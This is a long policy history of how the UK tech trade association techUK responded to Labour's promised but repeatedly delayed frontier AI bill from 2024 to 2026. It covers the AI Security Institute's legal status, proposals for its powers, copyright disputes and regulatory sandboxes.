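# techUK and the UK frontier AI bill, 2024 to 2026

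## techUK and the law that Labour promised

techUK is the main trade association of the British technology industry. In its manifesto for the general election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised to place legal requirements on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but by December 2026 it had introduced no such bill. For more than two years, then, techUK and everyone else had been commenting on a law that had no text.

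The promised law concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran AI policy until the government abolished it in 2026. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) defines a frontier model as one that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the abilities of today's most advanced models. This definition is relative, so the models it covers change over time, and a model at the frontier in early 2024 was far behind it by late 2026. A law in these terms would need a way to decide repeatedly which companies it bound. There would never be many of them, since DSIT wrote of a "small number of organisations".

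Britain already had another approach, point-of-use regulation, in which the regulator for each sector oversees how AI is used there. The financial regulator oversees a bank's chatbot, and the medicines regulator oversees software that helps to diagnose patients. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, made the usual argument for this to a House of Lords inquiry. He said that using a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write poetry carries different risks from using one to recommend medical treatment (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). At the same hearing Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, described a weakness of the approach. The medicines regulator can tell a developer that its model must not discriminate when it is part of a medical device,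 but it cannot change how the same model behaves for everybody else. A frontier AI law would apply earlier in the supply chain, to the developer.

Such a promise becomes law in stages. Each session of Parliament opens with the King's Speech, in which the government lists the laws it plans. On a contested subject, ministers often hold a consultation first, publishing proposals and inviting comments. They then introduce a bill, the draft text of the law, which both Houses debate and amend. The bill becomes an Act when both Houses agree on it and the King gives his assent. A bill still unfinished when the session ends normally falls, unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. The government is not obliged to introduce a bill mentioned in the King's Speech.

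### How techUK forms its positions

techUK (2025) put its membership at over 1,100 companies, more than 700 of them small or medium-sized. Very few of these could train a frontier model, so a frontier AI bill would directly bind only a handful of the firms for which techUK speaks. Many of the others would feel it as customers of the companies it did bind.

techUK has around 100 working groups and 21 staffed programmes, each with a steering board led by members. In 2024 it answered more than 50 government consultations and recorded over 100 engagements with ministers, peers and MPs. techUK says its Public Policy Group, which is open to every member, exists partly to "build industry consensus". A published techUK position is therefore one its members could agree on, or at least accept, and may differ from what any one of them would have written alone.

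techUK's central group on AI in this period was the AI and Data Analytics Leadership Committee. techUK formed it in August 2024 for a two-year term, to choose which issues the association should take up and to lead its policy responses (techUK, 2024). Under its terms of reference, members must work for a techUK member company, each company may have only one seat, and each seat carries one vote. The chair can cast an extra vote to break a tie. Outsiders see the agreed response but very little of the argument behind it. Meeting notes go to members, and the committee can discuss sensitive matters under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

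techUK is open about the purpose. In a leaflet for its AI programme techUK offers members the chance to influence British AI policy, "including potential future regulation", in ways that benefit their business. This is ordinary work for a trade association, and a reason to read its submissions as advocacy.

techUK also gives evidence to Parliament, in person and in writing. Neil Ross, then its associate director for policy, appeared before the Commons European Scrutiny Committee in July 2023 for *Regulating after Brexit* (2023). techUK usually submits written evidence later, once a bill has clauses to argue over. In one such submission, it asked Parliament to require consultation on the bill's secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers write after an Act has passed. It never had clauses of a frontier AI bill to work on.

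Of the big AI developers, Google and Microsoft are members of techUK, which named both in a January 2026 announcement about AI training for workers (techUK, 2026). Microsoft also had a seat on the AI committee, along with Amazon and the chip maker NVIDIA. techUK has not said whether Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic are members. None of the three appears on the committee's list or on the main board, which includes people from BT, BAE Systems, Salesforce, Intel and Samsung. They could still be members, because most members sit on neither body, and Google is missing from both lists too. There is therefore no basis for treating a techUK statement as the view of OpenAI or Anthropic, or for assuming that they are outside the association.

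### The AI Security Institute and what a statute would change

The idea of giving the AI Security Institute (AISI) a basis in law recurred throughout these years. AISI tests advanced AI models for the British government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, following an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: testing models, doing research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its testers would look for models that help people carry out cyber attacks or make weapons, harm to society such as biased outputs, weak safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. According to the same document, AISI "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and has no responsibility for decisions to release a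 model.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had dropped societal risks and no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, gave a different account in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the new name better fitted priorities the team had "always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech.

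Neither account is quite right. Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them, so loss of control was still on the agenda. But "always" is inaccurate, because the 2023 plan put bias and discrimination among the first things to test.

techUK has worked with the institute from early on. Following AISI's plans and progress is a "key program priority" in techUK's *AI Safety and Security* (2024), as is putting member companies in touch with it. By June 2026 the two were also partners of a sort. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, techUK leads the industry group in a consortium on AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems, while AISI helps with the work on measurement.

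AISI can test a company's unreleased model only if the company lets it. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers made voluntary commitments to share their most powerful models with governments for testing, and no law enforces them. Kyle's 2025 statement likewise said the government tests models through partnerships with the companies. Later agreements put some of this in writing but left it voluntary. OpenAI (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding with the British government in July 2025, and *The UK is now a key strategic partner for OpenAI* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that it formalised the sharing of technical information with AISI. A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do, and either can withdraw.

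The institute's own existence is just as informal. Kyle renamed it by announcement, without a vote in Parliament, and a later minister could narrow its work or close it the same way. A body has a statutory footing when an Act of Parliament sets its existence, duties or powers, and ministers would then have to go back to Parliament to change whatever the Act fixed. A statutory footing does not by itself settle whether AISI would be independent, could insist on seeing a model, or could regulate, although people often use the phrase as if it did.

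Legal independence concerns the institute's relationship with ministers. An Act could make AISI a separate body with its own board, have it report to Parliament, and limit what a minister may tell it to do. OpenAI and Google would still be able to choose which models to share with it, and when.

A legal right of access would require developers to give the institute a model, or information about it, and Parliament would set a penalty for refusing. The institute's testers could stay inside government, under a minister. The institute would no longer depend on voluntary commitments, as it still would if it were only made independent of government.

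Neither would give AISI the power to regulate, which means setting rules, ordering changes, imposing fines or stopping a release. If the institute had only a right of access, it could find a dangerous flaw in a model but would have to let the company decide what to do about it. Existing regulators have different combinations of these powers. Ostmann told the Communications and Digital Committee that only some can write their own rules, that many have little power to demand information, and that some must go to court to enforce anything. A call to put AISI "on a statutory footing" is therefore vague unless the speaker specifies which of these powers the Act should contain.

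### Positions before the July 2024 election

techUK's fullest statement from before the election is the evidence that Katherine Holden, its head of data analytics, AI and digital ID, gave to the same Lords committee on 17 October 2023. The hearing dealt with a white paper, a formal statement of policy, that the Conservative government had published that March. It proposed no new AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five common principles, and a new "central function" would coordinate them.

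Lord Kamall asked whether individual sector regulators would handle large language models better than a single statutory AI regulator. Holden favoured the sector regulators. She argued that they know the existing rules in their fields and how companies there use the technology, so they are well placed to spot gaps. She called the government's approach "proportionate, risk-based and outcomes-focused". But she said that Britain had more than 95 regulators and that some had not yet thought about AI. She said they needed money and a shared definition of a high-risk use, since separate definitions would cause "considerable confusion".

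That was the job of the central function, on which Holden went further than the government. techUK's members wanted the function to be "meaningfully independent" of the political cycle and of ministers, and to report almost directly to Parliament. When Baroness Featherstone asked about the trade-offs, Holden answered that a statutory footing would take more resources and parliamentary time, but that members wanted a body whose mandate would survive a change of minister or an election, because certainty helps companies to invest. She came close to asking for a statute but did not ask for one. She was discussing a coordinator of regulators, and AISI did not yet exist, so nothing she said that day amounts to a techUK position on AISI's legal status.

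Holden was more cautious about new powers. She said many regulators already had sufficient powers over large language models, and pointed to the data protection regulator's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot. She wanted a central review of which risks were really new before Parliament added any powers, and warned against "a knee-jerk response". She also agreed "completely" with Ostmann on the importance of registries, auditing and standards. He had just mentioned a proposal that companies should register their models in a central database and report on capabilities and incidents. Holden described these as ideas to "progress further", which stopped short of backing a legal duty.

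Baroness Harding asked the question closest to a future frontier AI bill, which was whether existing regulators could deal with the developers of the underlying models. Birtwistle thought that most could not. He called this the big gap in the government's plan and wanted the companies' voluntary commitments to eventually become the basis of a legal framework. Holden replied that the central function could look at the whole supply chain and work out which regulator was responsible for a problem. She also wanted more work to promote AI assurance along that chain, so that problems could be found and dealt with quickly. Neither of Holden's proposals would give a regulator new powers over developers, which was the gap Birtwistle described.

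Four months later, in February 2024, the government moved towards binding rules for developers. In its response to the white paper consultation, DSIT kept the sector-based system and set aside £10 million to improve regulators' skills. It also made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations that build highly capable general-purpose AI, and accepted that every country would eventually need legislation. DSIT argued that acting before anyone properly understood the risks could do harm, so it gave no date and promised only that "we will legislate when we are confident".

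Labour's promise was firmer about timing but not very different in substance. The manifesto offered "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. In June 2024, weeks before the election, Kyle said at London Tech Week that Labour would require frontier AI companies to "release their safety data" and aimed to write the standards in the existing voluntary code into law. Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* (2024), which reported these remarks, described the plan as putting those standards "on a statutory footing", the phrase Holden had used about a coordinating body. The disclosure duty Kyle described would not have made AISI independent or allowed anyone to block a model. The new government's first King's Speech repeated the promise in July 2024 but named no AI bill.

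## July 2024 to January 2025: techUK's response to plans for a narrow bill

On 17 July 2024 the King told Parliament that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". This wording was weaker than that of the day's other pledges, several of which began "A Bill will be introduced". In the official text, the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), a bill's name usually follows each pledge in brackets. The Employment Rights Bill is named after the sentence on workers' rights, but no bill is named after the next sentence, on AI. The programme contained more than 35 bills, but according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) the government "stopped short of proposing any specific laws" on AI.

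Euronews (2024) reported that Britain had been widely predicted to announce something similar to the EU AI Act, which covers AI across the economy and sets stricter rules for riskier uses. In *The first King's Speech of the new Government sets economic growth*, published the same day, techUK described the expected bill as a "narrow AI Bill" dealing with frontier models and called its omission a "notable absence". It thought the government would very likely spend the coming months consulting on AI legislation.

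When techUK called the AI bill a "notable absence", it was comparing the speech with two weeks of advance briefing about its contents, rather than complaining. It expressed neither regret nor relief that the frontier AI bill was missing, though it did give opinions on other technology bills. It called the data bill "a very welcome addition" and said industry would welcome the commitment to update cyber security law.

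Julian David, techUK's chief executive, came closer to taking a position. He said industry and government had a huge amount to work through, including "close collaboration with industry" in drafting new laws on AI and employment rights, to find "the right balance between new laws and promoting the economic growth" that the prime minister wanted. David assumed that ministers would legislate on AI and did not ask them to drop the plan, but he was clearly worried that a law could slow growth. He did not say which companies the law should cover, what it should require of them, or what should happen to AISI, so his statement was compatible with both a strict law and a very light one.

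Tech Monitor reported that techUK and others had "cautiously welcomed" the government's legislative proposals. Those proposals covered a long list of bills, most of them unrelated to AI, so the report is poor evidence of support for a frontier AI law.

### Kyle's two-part bill

Peter Kyle gave some of the detail nine days later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The statement was mostly about growth, and in it Kyle asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a plan for expanding the AI industry and getting more organisations to use the technology. In the last few paragraphs, Kyle said the law would put AISI on a statutory footing and give it "a permanent remit". It would apply to a small number of developers, create no new rules for people using AI, and concentrate on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". He promised to launch a consultation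 "shortly".

Computing reported that Kyle then reassured technology firms in person that this would not be a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one on which politicians hang measures that have little to do with its purpose. Its two measures would make the companies' existing voluntary agreements with the government legally binding and, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UKTN's *Getting AI legislation right for startups must start with a shared definition*, turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that works at some distance from ministers. UKTN expected the bill before the end of 2024.

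By November the date had slipped. Kyle told a Financial Times conference on 6 November that the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", but that it should legally bind leading developers. AISI was then a directorate of his department, and he wanted it to have "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduced a report that he had promised to present the bill in the current parliament. Tech Monitor wrote that he would present it in the current parliamentary session. These were different deadlines, since a parliament can last five years and a session usually lasts about one, but both outlets also reported that he meant to legislate within about a year.

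Neither version settled which voluntary commitments would become law. Two weeks after Kyle's speech, a minister told the House of Lords that the legislation would build on those made at both the Bletchley and Seoul summits (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). At Bletchley the companies agreed to let governments test models before release, while the Seoul commitments, which 16 companies made in 2024, were largely about a company's own conduct. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, listed the Seoul commitments: assess a model's risks throughout its life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how to stay within them, and have a process for models that exceed them. Making the Bletchley agreement binding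 would have given AISI something like a right of access. Making the Seoul commitments binding would have required companies to manage risk, and someone would have had to decide whether a threshold was good enough. The institute warned that not all of the Seoul commitments would translate easily into law.

techUK published a notice about Kyle's conference appearance on the same day. techUK's *DSIT Secretary of State Announces RTA AI Assurance Initiative* (2024) opened with another of his announcements, a government report on the market for AI assurance, and its headline put the potential growth of that market at £6.5 billion.

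### The cyber security response of August 2024

techUK's most detailed submission on AI in these months concerned a voluntary code. The previous government had asked for views on a code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which officials hoped to turn into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body. techUK (2024) replied on 9 August. Most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to apply existing security standards to AI first and then look for gaps. Some also objected that the draft contained requirements, when a code of practice should contain recommendations, and that it was too immature to become an international standard.

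The code had little in common with the planned frontier AI bill, so objecting to the code did not imply opposing the bill. The code was voluntary, dealt only with security, and applied to ordinary developers and operators as well as the handful of companies Kyle had in mind. A member could think the code redundant because existing standards already covered software security, and still want a law on frontier models, for which no established standards existed.

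The submission does mention "a future AI Bill", however. techUK wanted "much more detail" on how the code would fit with that bill and with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, because companies might otherwise face conflicting or duplicate requirements. It urged the government to defer "these matters" until after a consultation that included draft legal texts. The wording leaves it unclear whether techUK wanted the whole code to wait or only the question of how it would fit with the bills, but the request for draft text is clear. That was techUK's most specific request related to an AI bill in these months. It concerned how ministers should prepare the law and did not commit techUK to supporting or opposing what the law would do.

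Some members doubted that any voluntary code would have "enough teeth" to influence the companies that most needed guidance, and noted that companies had ignored some earlier schemes. They cited the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 as good regulation that had changed behaviour, helped by a regulator with enough expertise and money. They also hoped that any future regulatory framework for AI models would reflect the code's principles. Their doubts about voluntary codes are close to Kyle's reason for making voluntary commitments binding, but techUK reported them as a minority view.

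techUK also asked ministers for a roadmap showing how they would decide whether a voluntary code needed to become law. It had a precedent in mind. The rules on the security of internet-connected products had started as a voluntary code and taken about eight years to become regulation.

### The Action Plan

Clifford's plan came out on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations, and the government replied the same day. The government's promise about frontier AI is in a table near the end of its reply (UK Government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025). Clifford's 23rd recommendation was only that the government should keep supporting AISI and expand its research. The government agreed, and added that DSIT would consult on a law to protect the public from the "critical risks" of the next and most powerful models. It also said it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". The table gave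 spring 2025 as the delivery date.

This was less than Kyle had promised. He had said in July that the law "will place" AISI on a statutory footing, but in January the government said only that it intended to do so. The consultation due "shortly" had still not opened almost six months later. The entry does not cover voluntary commitments, which had been half of the bill, or how independent a statutory AISI would be. The date is also unclear, because the same entry includes AISI's funding, which depended on future spending reviews.

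*The UK's AI moment*, techUK's analysis that day, mentions none of this. techUK "strongly welcomes" the measures on regulation, but those it lists are about existing regulators: more money for AI expertise, annual reports on how they have helped innovation, and guidance from government departments. It also mentions Clifford's idea of a new central body with statutory powers, but this was unrelated to AISI. The body would have had a "higher risk tolerance" and stepped in where regulators were too slow to support innovation. techUK's only comment on the law itself was that the government would "set out its approach to AI regulation". Its criticisms were about other matters, including vague timelines for new computing capacity, visas, and the lack of a commitment to an exascale supercomputer.

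The following week David sent members a review of techUK's achievements, *A note from techUK CEO, Julian David*. It lists manifesto promises that techUK had been asking for, including planning reform, better data sharing and a more industrial approach to AI. The list does not include binding rules for frontier developers, and his priorities for 2025 do not include a frontier AI bill. Those priorities begin with the Action Plan and also include the Procurement Act and English devolution.

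Sue Daley, techUK's director of technology and innovation, whose job included AI policy, covered similar topics at greater length in a 2025 article, *From plan to action*. She set out the actions techUK believed were critical to the plan's success, which concerned computing power, data, skills and AI adoption. The specific requests included involving industry early in the government's compute strategy and bringing back an online guide to digital training. She did not mention AISI or the promised consultation on frontier models.

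Daley's article and David's note are reasonable evidence of techUK's priorities, because its senior staff had room to name a dozen things and did not include the frontier AI bill. The two pieces are much weaker evidence of what techUK thought about the bill. Daley was writing about how to carry out a growth plan, and an association may leave a subject out because its members disagree or because there is still no text to discuss.

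### The dispute over AISI's powers

The government had said AISI would become a statutory body, but not what the body could do. In September 2024, the Tony Blair Institute had proposed in a paper written with academics and other specialists that Parliament make AISI independent, with "limited political control", and give it no regulatory role. The institute argued that AISI, like the National Physical Laboratory, had earned respect for its technical expertise, and that companies would stop trusting it if it became a regulator. An earlier government had meant to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, and the institute thought this had made the centre less effective.

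Under this plan AISI would monitor whether companies kept to the rules and publish what it found, while existing regulators did most of the enforcing. Until the regulators' responsibilities were clear, ministers might impose penalties using AISI's evidence. This weakens the argument about trust, because a company facing a fine over AISI's findings may not care much that a minister imposed it. The argument also works best while access is voluntary. A company that had to hand over its models could not respond to a tougher AISI by withholding them, although it could still be less helpful.

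ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, wanted AISI to be a regulator with strong powers. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* says the government had "already promised" to move AISI from an advisory to a statutory body. That fairly describes the January reply, but the government had not promised a regulator. Under ControlAI's plan, AISI would require separate licences for developers training any model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, for data centres and cloud providers whose equipment could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and for companies building applications on a licensed model. A new board could order models to be shut down, and the regulator would ban some capabilities outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

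This would cover far more companies than Kyle's bill. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would take about three years to reach the training threshold, so the second licence would apply to sites much too small to train a frontier model in any practical time. Amazon and Microsoft, which both had seats on techUK's AI committee, would presumably need the second licence as cloud providers.

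ControlAI bases its case on the size of the danger and on companies' ability to break voluntary commitments without penalty. If the danger is that great, a body that can only publish its findings is not enough. But enforcement is difficult. The Tony Blair Institute pointed out that most AI development happens outside Britain, that fines have little effect on the companies involved, and that Britain could hardly block a release worldwide by itself. ControlAI does not explain how a British licence would stop a company from training a model in the United States. The institute's own plan has the same problem, but it depends less on being able to stop anyone.

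No techUK statement from this period on whether AISI should become a regulator has been found. techUK's published material on AISI was descriptive, such as a May 2024 overview in a series explaining public research bodies (techUK, 2024). People from Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, but the list of contributors includes nobody from techUK. The Tony Blair Institute also noted that contributing did not mean endorsing every point, so Microsoft's involvement does not show its view of AISI's powers, let alone techUK's.

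## February 2025 to June 2026: what techUK said as the bill was postponed

The consultation the government had promised for spring 2025 did not open that spring. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cited three Labour sources who said the bill would not appear until at least the summer. It reported that ministers were reconsidering because the new American administration opposed AI regulation, and they did not want to discourage investment by American companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* gave the same reason. In March the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) linked the delay to Britain's refusal to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised "excessive" regulation.

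In Parliament, ministers did not mention the United States. When an MP asked whether AISI might get regulatory powers, including oversight of frontier models, Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, replied in writing on 31 March that the government was "continuing to refine its proposals" and would launch a consultation "in due course" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). A month later the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers that the government was "most certainly not going backwards", and pointed to AISI's testing of models and to extra help for regulators (Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025)). The American explanation depends on anonymous sources, but it does account for why a bill with only two measures suddenly needed more work.

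The government then widened the bill. On 22 May Kyle promised the Commons "comprehensive" legislation on AI and copyright but gave no date, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) records. By July he had postponed a comprehensive AI bill until the next session of Parliament, which Lewis Silkin (2025) expected to begin in May 2026. In October, Chambers and Partners' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025) reported that ministers had dropped a quick, focused bill in favour of a more far-reaching one, and that it was unclear whether the new bill would still make companies submit models to AISI. Frontier developers' duties would now have to wait for a settlement on copyright, which was much harder to reach.

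Ministers' answers changed too. In July an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark told Parliament on 18 July that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". She mentioned neither AISI nor legislation, although in March she had written of a clear "ambition to bring forward legislation".

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further* (2025), Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, urged Kendall to put AISI on a statutory footing and give it regulatory powers. Ministers' answers changed little. Asked in October about binding functions for AISI, Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the Lords, described its research and repeated the point-of-use policy (UK Parliament). On 17 November she said "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial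 Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In December the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025) called the bill "postponed indefinitely", though ministers had not said that.

The point-of-use policy does not explain the delay well. Kyle's bill was aimed at a few developers, and the word "most" in Clark's answer allows for that kind of exception.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, came closer to giving a reason in February 2026, in evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti suggested that Britain had no system for approving AI in advance like the one it has for medicines. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine. Regulators would mostly check whether a product complied with the law after release, and AISI would assess models before it. He preferred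 to deal with specific harms as they appeared, and said the government was seeking powers to close a gap in online safety law on chatbots. The policy is coherent, but testing before release was still voluntary.

### The letter of May 2025

techUK's most forceful writing about AI legislation that spring concerned copyright. The House of Lords kept adding requirements for AI developers to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a bill about other uses of data. On 19 May Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, wrote to Kyle asking him to keep resisting. Walker (2025) objected to "premature legislative changes" and said the amendments would circumvent a government consultation whose responses officials were still analysing. In a separate statement, techUK called the bill "fundamentally the wrong vehicle" and the amendments "piecemeal" and "late-stage". It also said it would support a legislative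 framework that was balanced and workable. techUK (2025) repeated the point about the vehicle four days after the letter.

These arguments are about procedure, as was techUK's August 2024 request for draft legal texts. techUK also had an obvious reason to ask Parliament to wait for the government's plan. Walker's letter supported the approach to copyright that the government had originally preferred, and the amendments threatened that approach.

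The same reasoning, applied to frontier AI, would count against adding powers for AISI to an unrelated bill at a late stage, but not against a separate bill that followed a proper consultation. But the government did not hold the consultation. If techUK insisted on one before any law, and ministers kept putting it off, the practical result would be the same as if techUK had opposed the law, whatever its members wanted.

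### Three priorities for regulation

techUK came closest to specifying an AI law in a paragraph on its policy page, *AI & Data*, that begins "as the Government prepares to legislate on AI regulation". The page is undated, but it describes the Data (Use and Access) Act as already passed, so techUK must have written that part after June 2025. Between June and August 2026, techUK changed the team and contacts named on the page but kept the paragraph saying that a law was on its way. This looks more like an oversight than a sign that techUK had inside knowledge of a bill.

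techUK names three priorities. It wants liability and responsibility divided fairly along the AI supply chain (the page has "fair appointment", presumably for "apportionment"). It wants "timely and expert institutional oversight", which it says it works with AISI to support. And it wants rules that suit the whole economy, are proportionate, and do not accidentally stop companies from entering a market or growing. It does not say what legal provisions would achieve any of this, so an invented example may help.

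Suppose a firm of ten people sells software that ranks job applicants. The software runs on another company's large model, which the firm pays to use but cannot inspect. An employer buys the software, and it turns out to rank women below equally qualified men.

As the law stands, the employer is answerable to the women it rejected. DSIT told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". The contracts between the three companies determine who pays in the end. Louise Hooper, a barrister, said in evidence for the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) that in contracts between businesses "it is just left to the parties" to work out what is reasonable. A ten-person firm has little chance of negotiating with a company the size of Google. It might have to compensate the employer for a fault in a model it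 could never examine.

A law that divided liability could make the developer responsible for faults in the model and the small firm responsible for whatever it added, such as its own instructions or data. It could also stop the developer from using standard contract terms to avoid its share. The developer would probably also have to disclose test results, because otherwise nobody outside the company could show where the bias began.

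techUK has members at more than one point in this chain, and moving liability towards the developer would help some of them at the expense of others. They can all agree that the division should be fair, which may be why techUK stopped there.

AISI would be of limited use to the ten-person firm, since Kyle had said that AISI's work did not centre on bias. The equality and data protection regulators would deal with bias in hiring, so expert oversight would mean giving them people who can test a ranking system. Timing would matter because the developer might replace its model, and the firm's software could behave differently the next day. A law could require the developer to warn its customers and give regulators access before the change. techUK's wording would allow such a law, but it would equally allow the present voluntary arrangement with AISI. In that wording, techUK does not ask for AISI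 to have a statutory footing.

The third priority would protect the firm from duties designed for much larger companies. A law could let it rely on the developer's tests instead of repeating them, or increase its obligations as it grew. This is in some tension with the first priority, because if the law excuses the small firm from paying, the developer or the employer must pay, or the rejected applicants get nothing.

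Kyle's narrow bill would have needed little of this. techUK probably wrote the priorities when ministers were reportedly planning a broader bill, and they make more sense for that bill. techUK gave more detail when a regulator asked narrower questions. In February 2026 it sent the medicines regulator recommendations on AI in healthcare, covering liability, product classification and the monitoring of products already on sale (techUK, 2026).

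### The King's Speech of May 2026

The comprehensive bill was supposed to appear in the King's Speech of May 2026 but did not. techUK's commentary (techUK, 2026) covers twelve bills, two carried over from the previous session. It discusses water, railways and late payments, but does not mention a frontier AI bill or AISI.

In July 2024 techUK called the missing AI bill a "notable absence", but in May 2026 it did not mention the bill. The layout explains part of the difference, since techUK wrote about each announced bill in turn and the AI bill had no heading. techUK had probably also stopped expecting the bill, because ministers had been saying for ten months that AI should be regulated at the point of use. Its silence is therefore poor evidence that it welcomed the bill's absence.

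techUK called the programme "a statement of intent" and warned that some bills might be dropped because of speculation about the country's leadership. The prime minister changed a few months later. Walker said the industry wanted assurance that Parliament would not dilute the bills' "pro-growth ambitions". On AI, techUK was most interested in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create powers for regulatory sandboxes across the economy.

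A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product in real conditions while the authorities suspend particular rules and supervise the trial. DSIT had first proposed a sandbox for AI alone, called the AI Growth Lab. Its call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (2025), ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and concerned products "that current regulation hinders". techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025) gives planning, clinical care and robotics as the main examples. techUK welcomed the idea the day DSIT announced it and asked members which rules were holding up their products. The Chancellor then announced plans to legislate for the lab, as Narayan explained in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

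techUK's support for the new powers came with conditions. Some earlier sandboxes had not been useful, it wrote, and a good one needed clear rules on who could take part, real involvement by regulators, and "a genuine pathway for successful trials to become permanent". The last condition is the most contentious. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones feared that a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law for good. He called this a potential "Henry VIII power grab", after the term for powers that let ministers change Acts of Parliament without passing a new one.

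Both concerns are reasonable. A company has little reason to invest in a trial if its product becomes illegal again when the trial ends. But Parliament may have passed the suspended rule to protect people, and a successful trial with one company does not prove that everyone can do without the rule. Much depends on who approves the permanent change, but the government had not yet published the bill's text.

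Sandbox powers could not replace a frontier AI bill, because they relax existing rules for particular products, whereas the bill would have placed new duties on developers. A hospital trial might show that diagnostic software is safe for patients, but it would not show whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

### Adoption and voluntary assurance

In June techUK was working on the spread of AI through the economy. The government held an AI Adoption Summit on 8 June, and techUK (2026) used its analysis of the event to promote a new AI Adoption Coalition. The coalition's seven partners include Make UK, which represents manufacturers, and TheCityUK, which represents financial services. It would share good practice, identify common barriers and "hold Government to account" for its promises. techUK also agreed to help build a library of successful uses of AI and joined an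 alliance on jobs for young people.

The consortium on AI assurance, whose industry group techUK leads, is the part of this work closest to regulation. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics for people who check AI systems, define the skills they need, and set out what information they must get from their clients. techUK described these as building blocks for professional certification, probably starting with auditors. Because the code would apply to the people doing the checking and not to developers, a developer could still refuse to let them see its model, as it can refuse AISI.

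techUK expects the pressure on companies to come from the market. It says that investors already ask for evidence of assurance, that insurers take it into account, and that some buyers write AI governance into their contracts. Its Digital Ethics Summit in December 2025 had discussed the same three as incentives for responsible AI (techUK). This can work well when the customer would suffer from a failure and can buy elsewhere. A bank, for instance, can turn down lending software that nobody has audited. It works less well at the frontier, where there are few developers and the worst harms, such as a major cyber attack, would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. techUK did not present assurance as a replacement for a frontier AI law, but in the first half of 2026 it had a good deal to say about assurance and very little about the law.

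### Lord Holmes's case for a law

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, was among the most persistent advocates of legislation in these years. He introduced an AI bill in 2023 and restated the case for it in February 2026. Holmes explains in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* that his bill would put principles such as safety, transparency and fairness into statute, and create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, find gaps between them and watch for system-wide risks. The bill is much broader than the one Labour promised, and concerns job seekers and benefit claimants as well as frontier developers.

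Holmes argues that the existing system is uneven because its principles are voluntary, some regulators have little experience of AI, and some uses of AI have no competent regulator. People treated unfairly by an AI system may have no way to challenge the decision. He cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. In the June debate he argued that regulation and innovation are compatible, and gave telecoms as an example of an industry that regulation had helped to grow.

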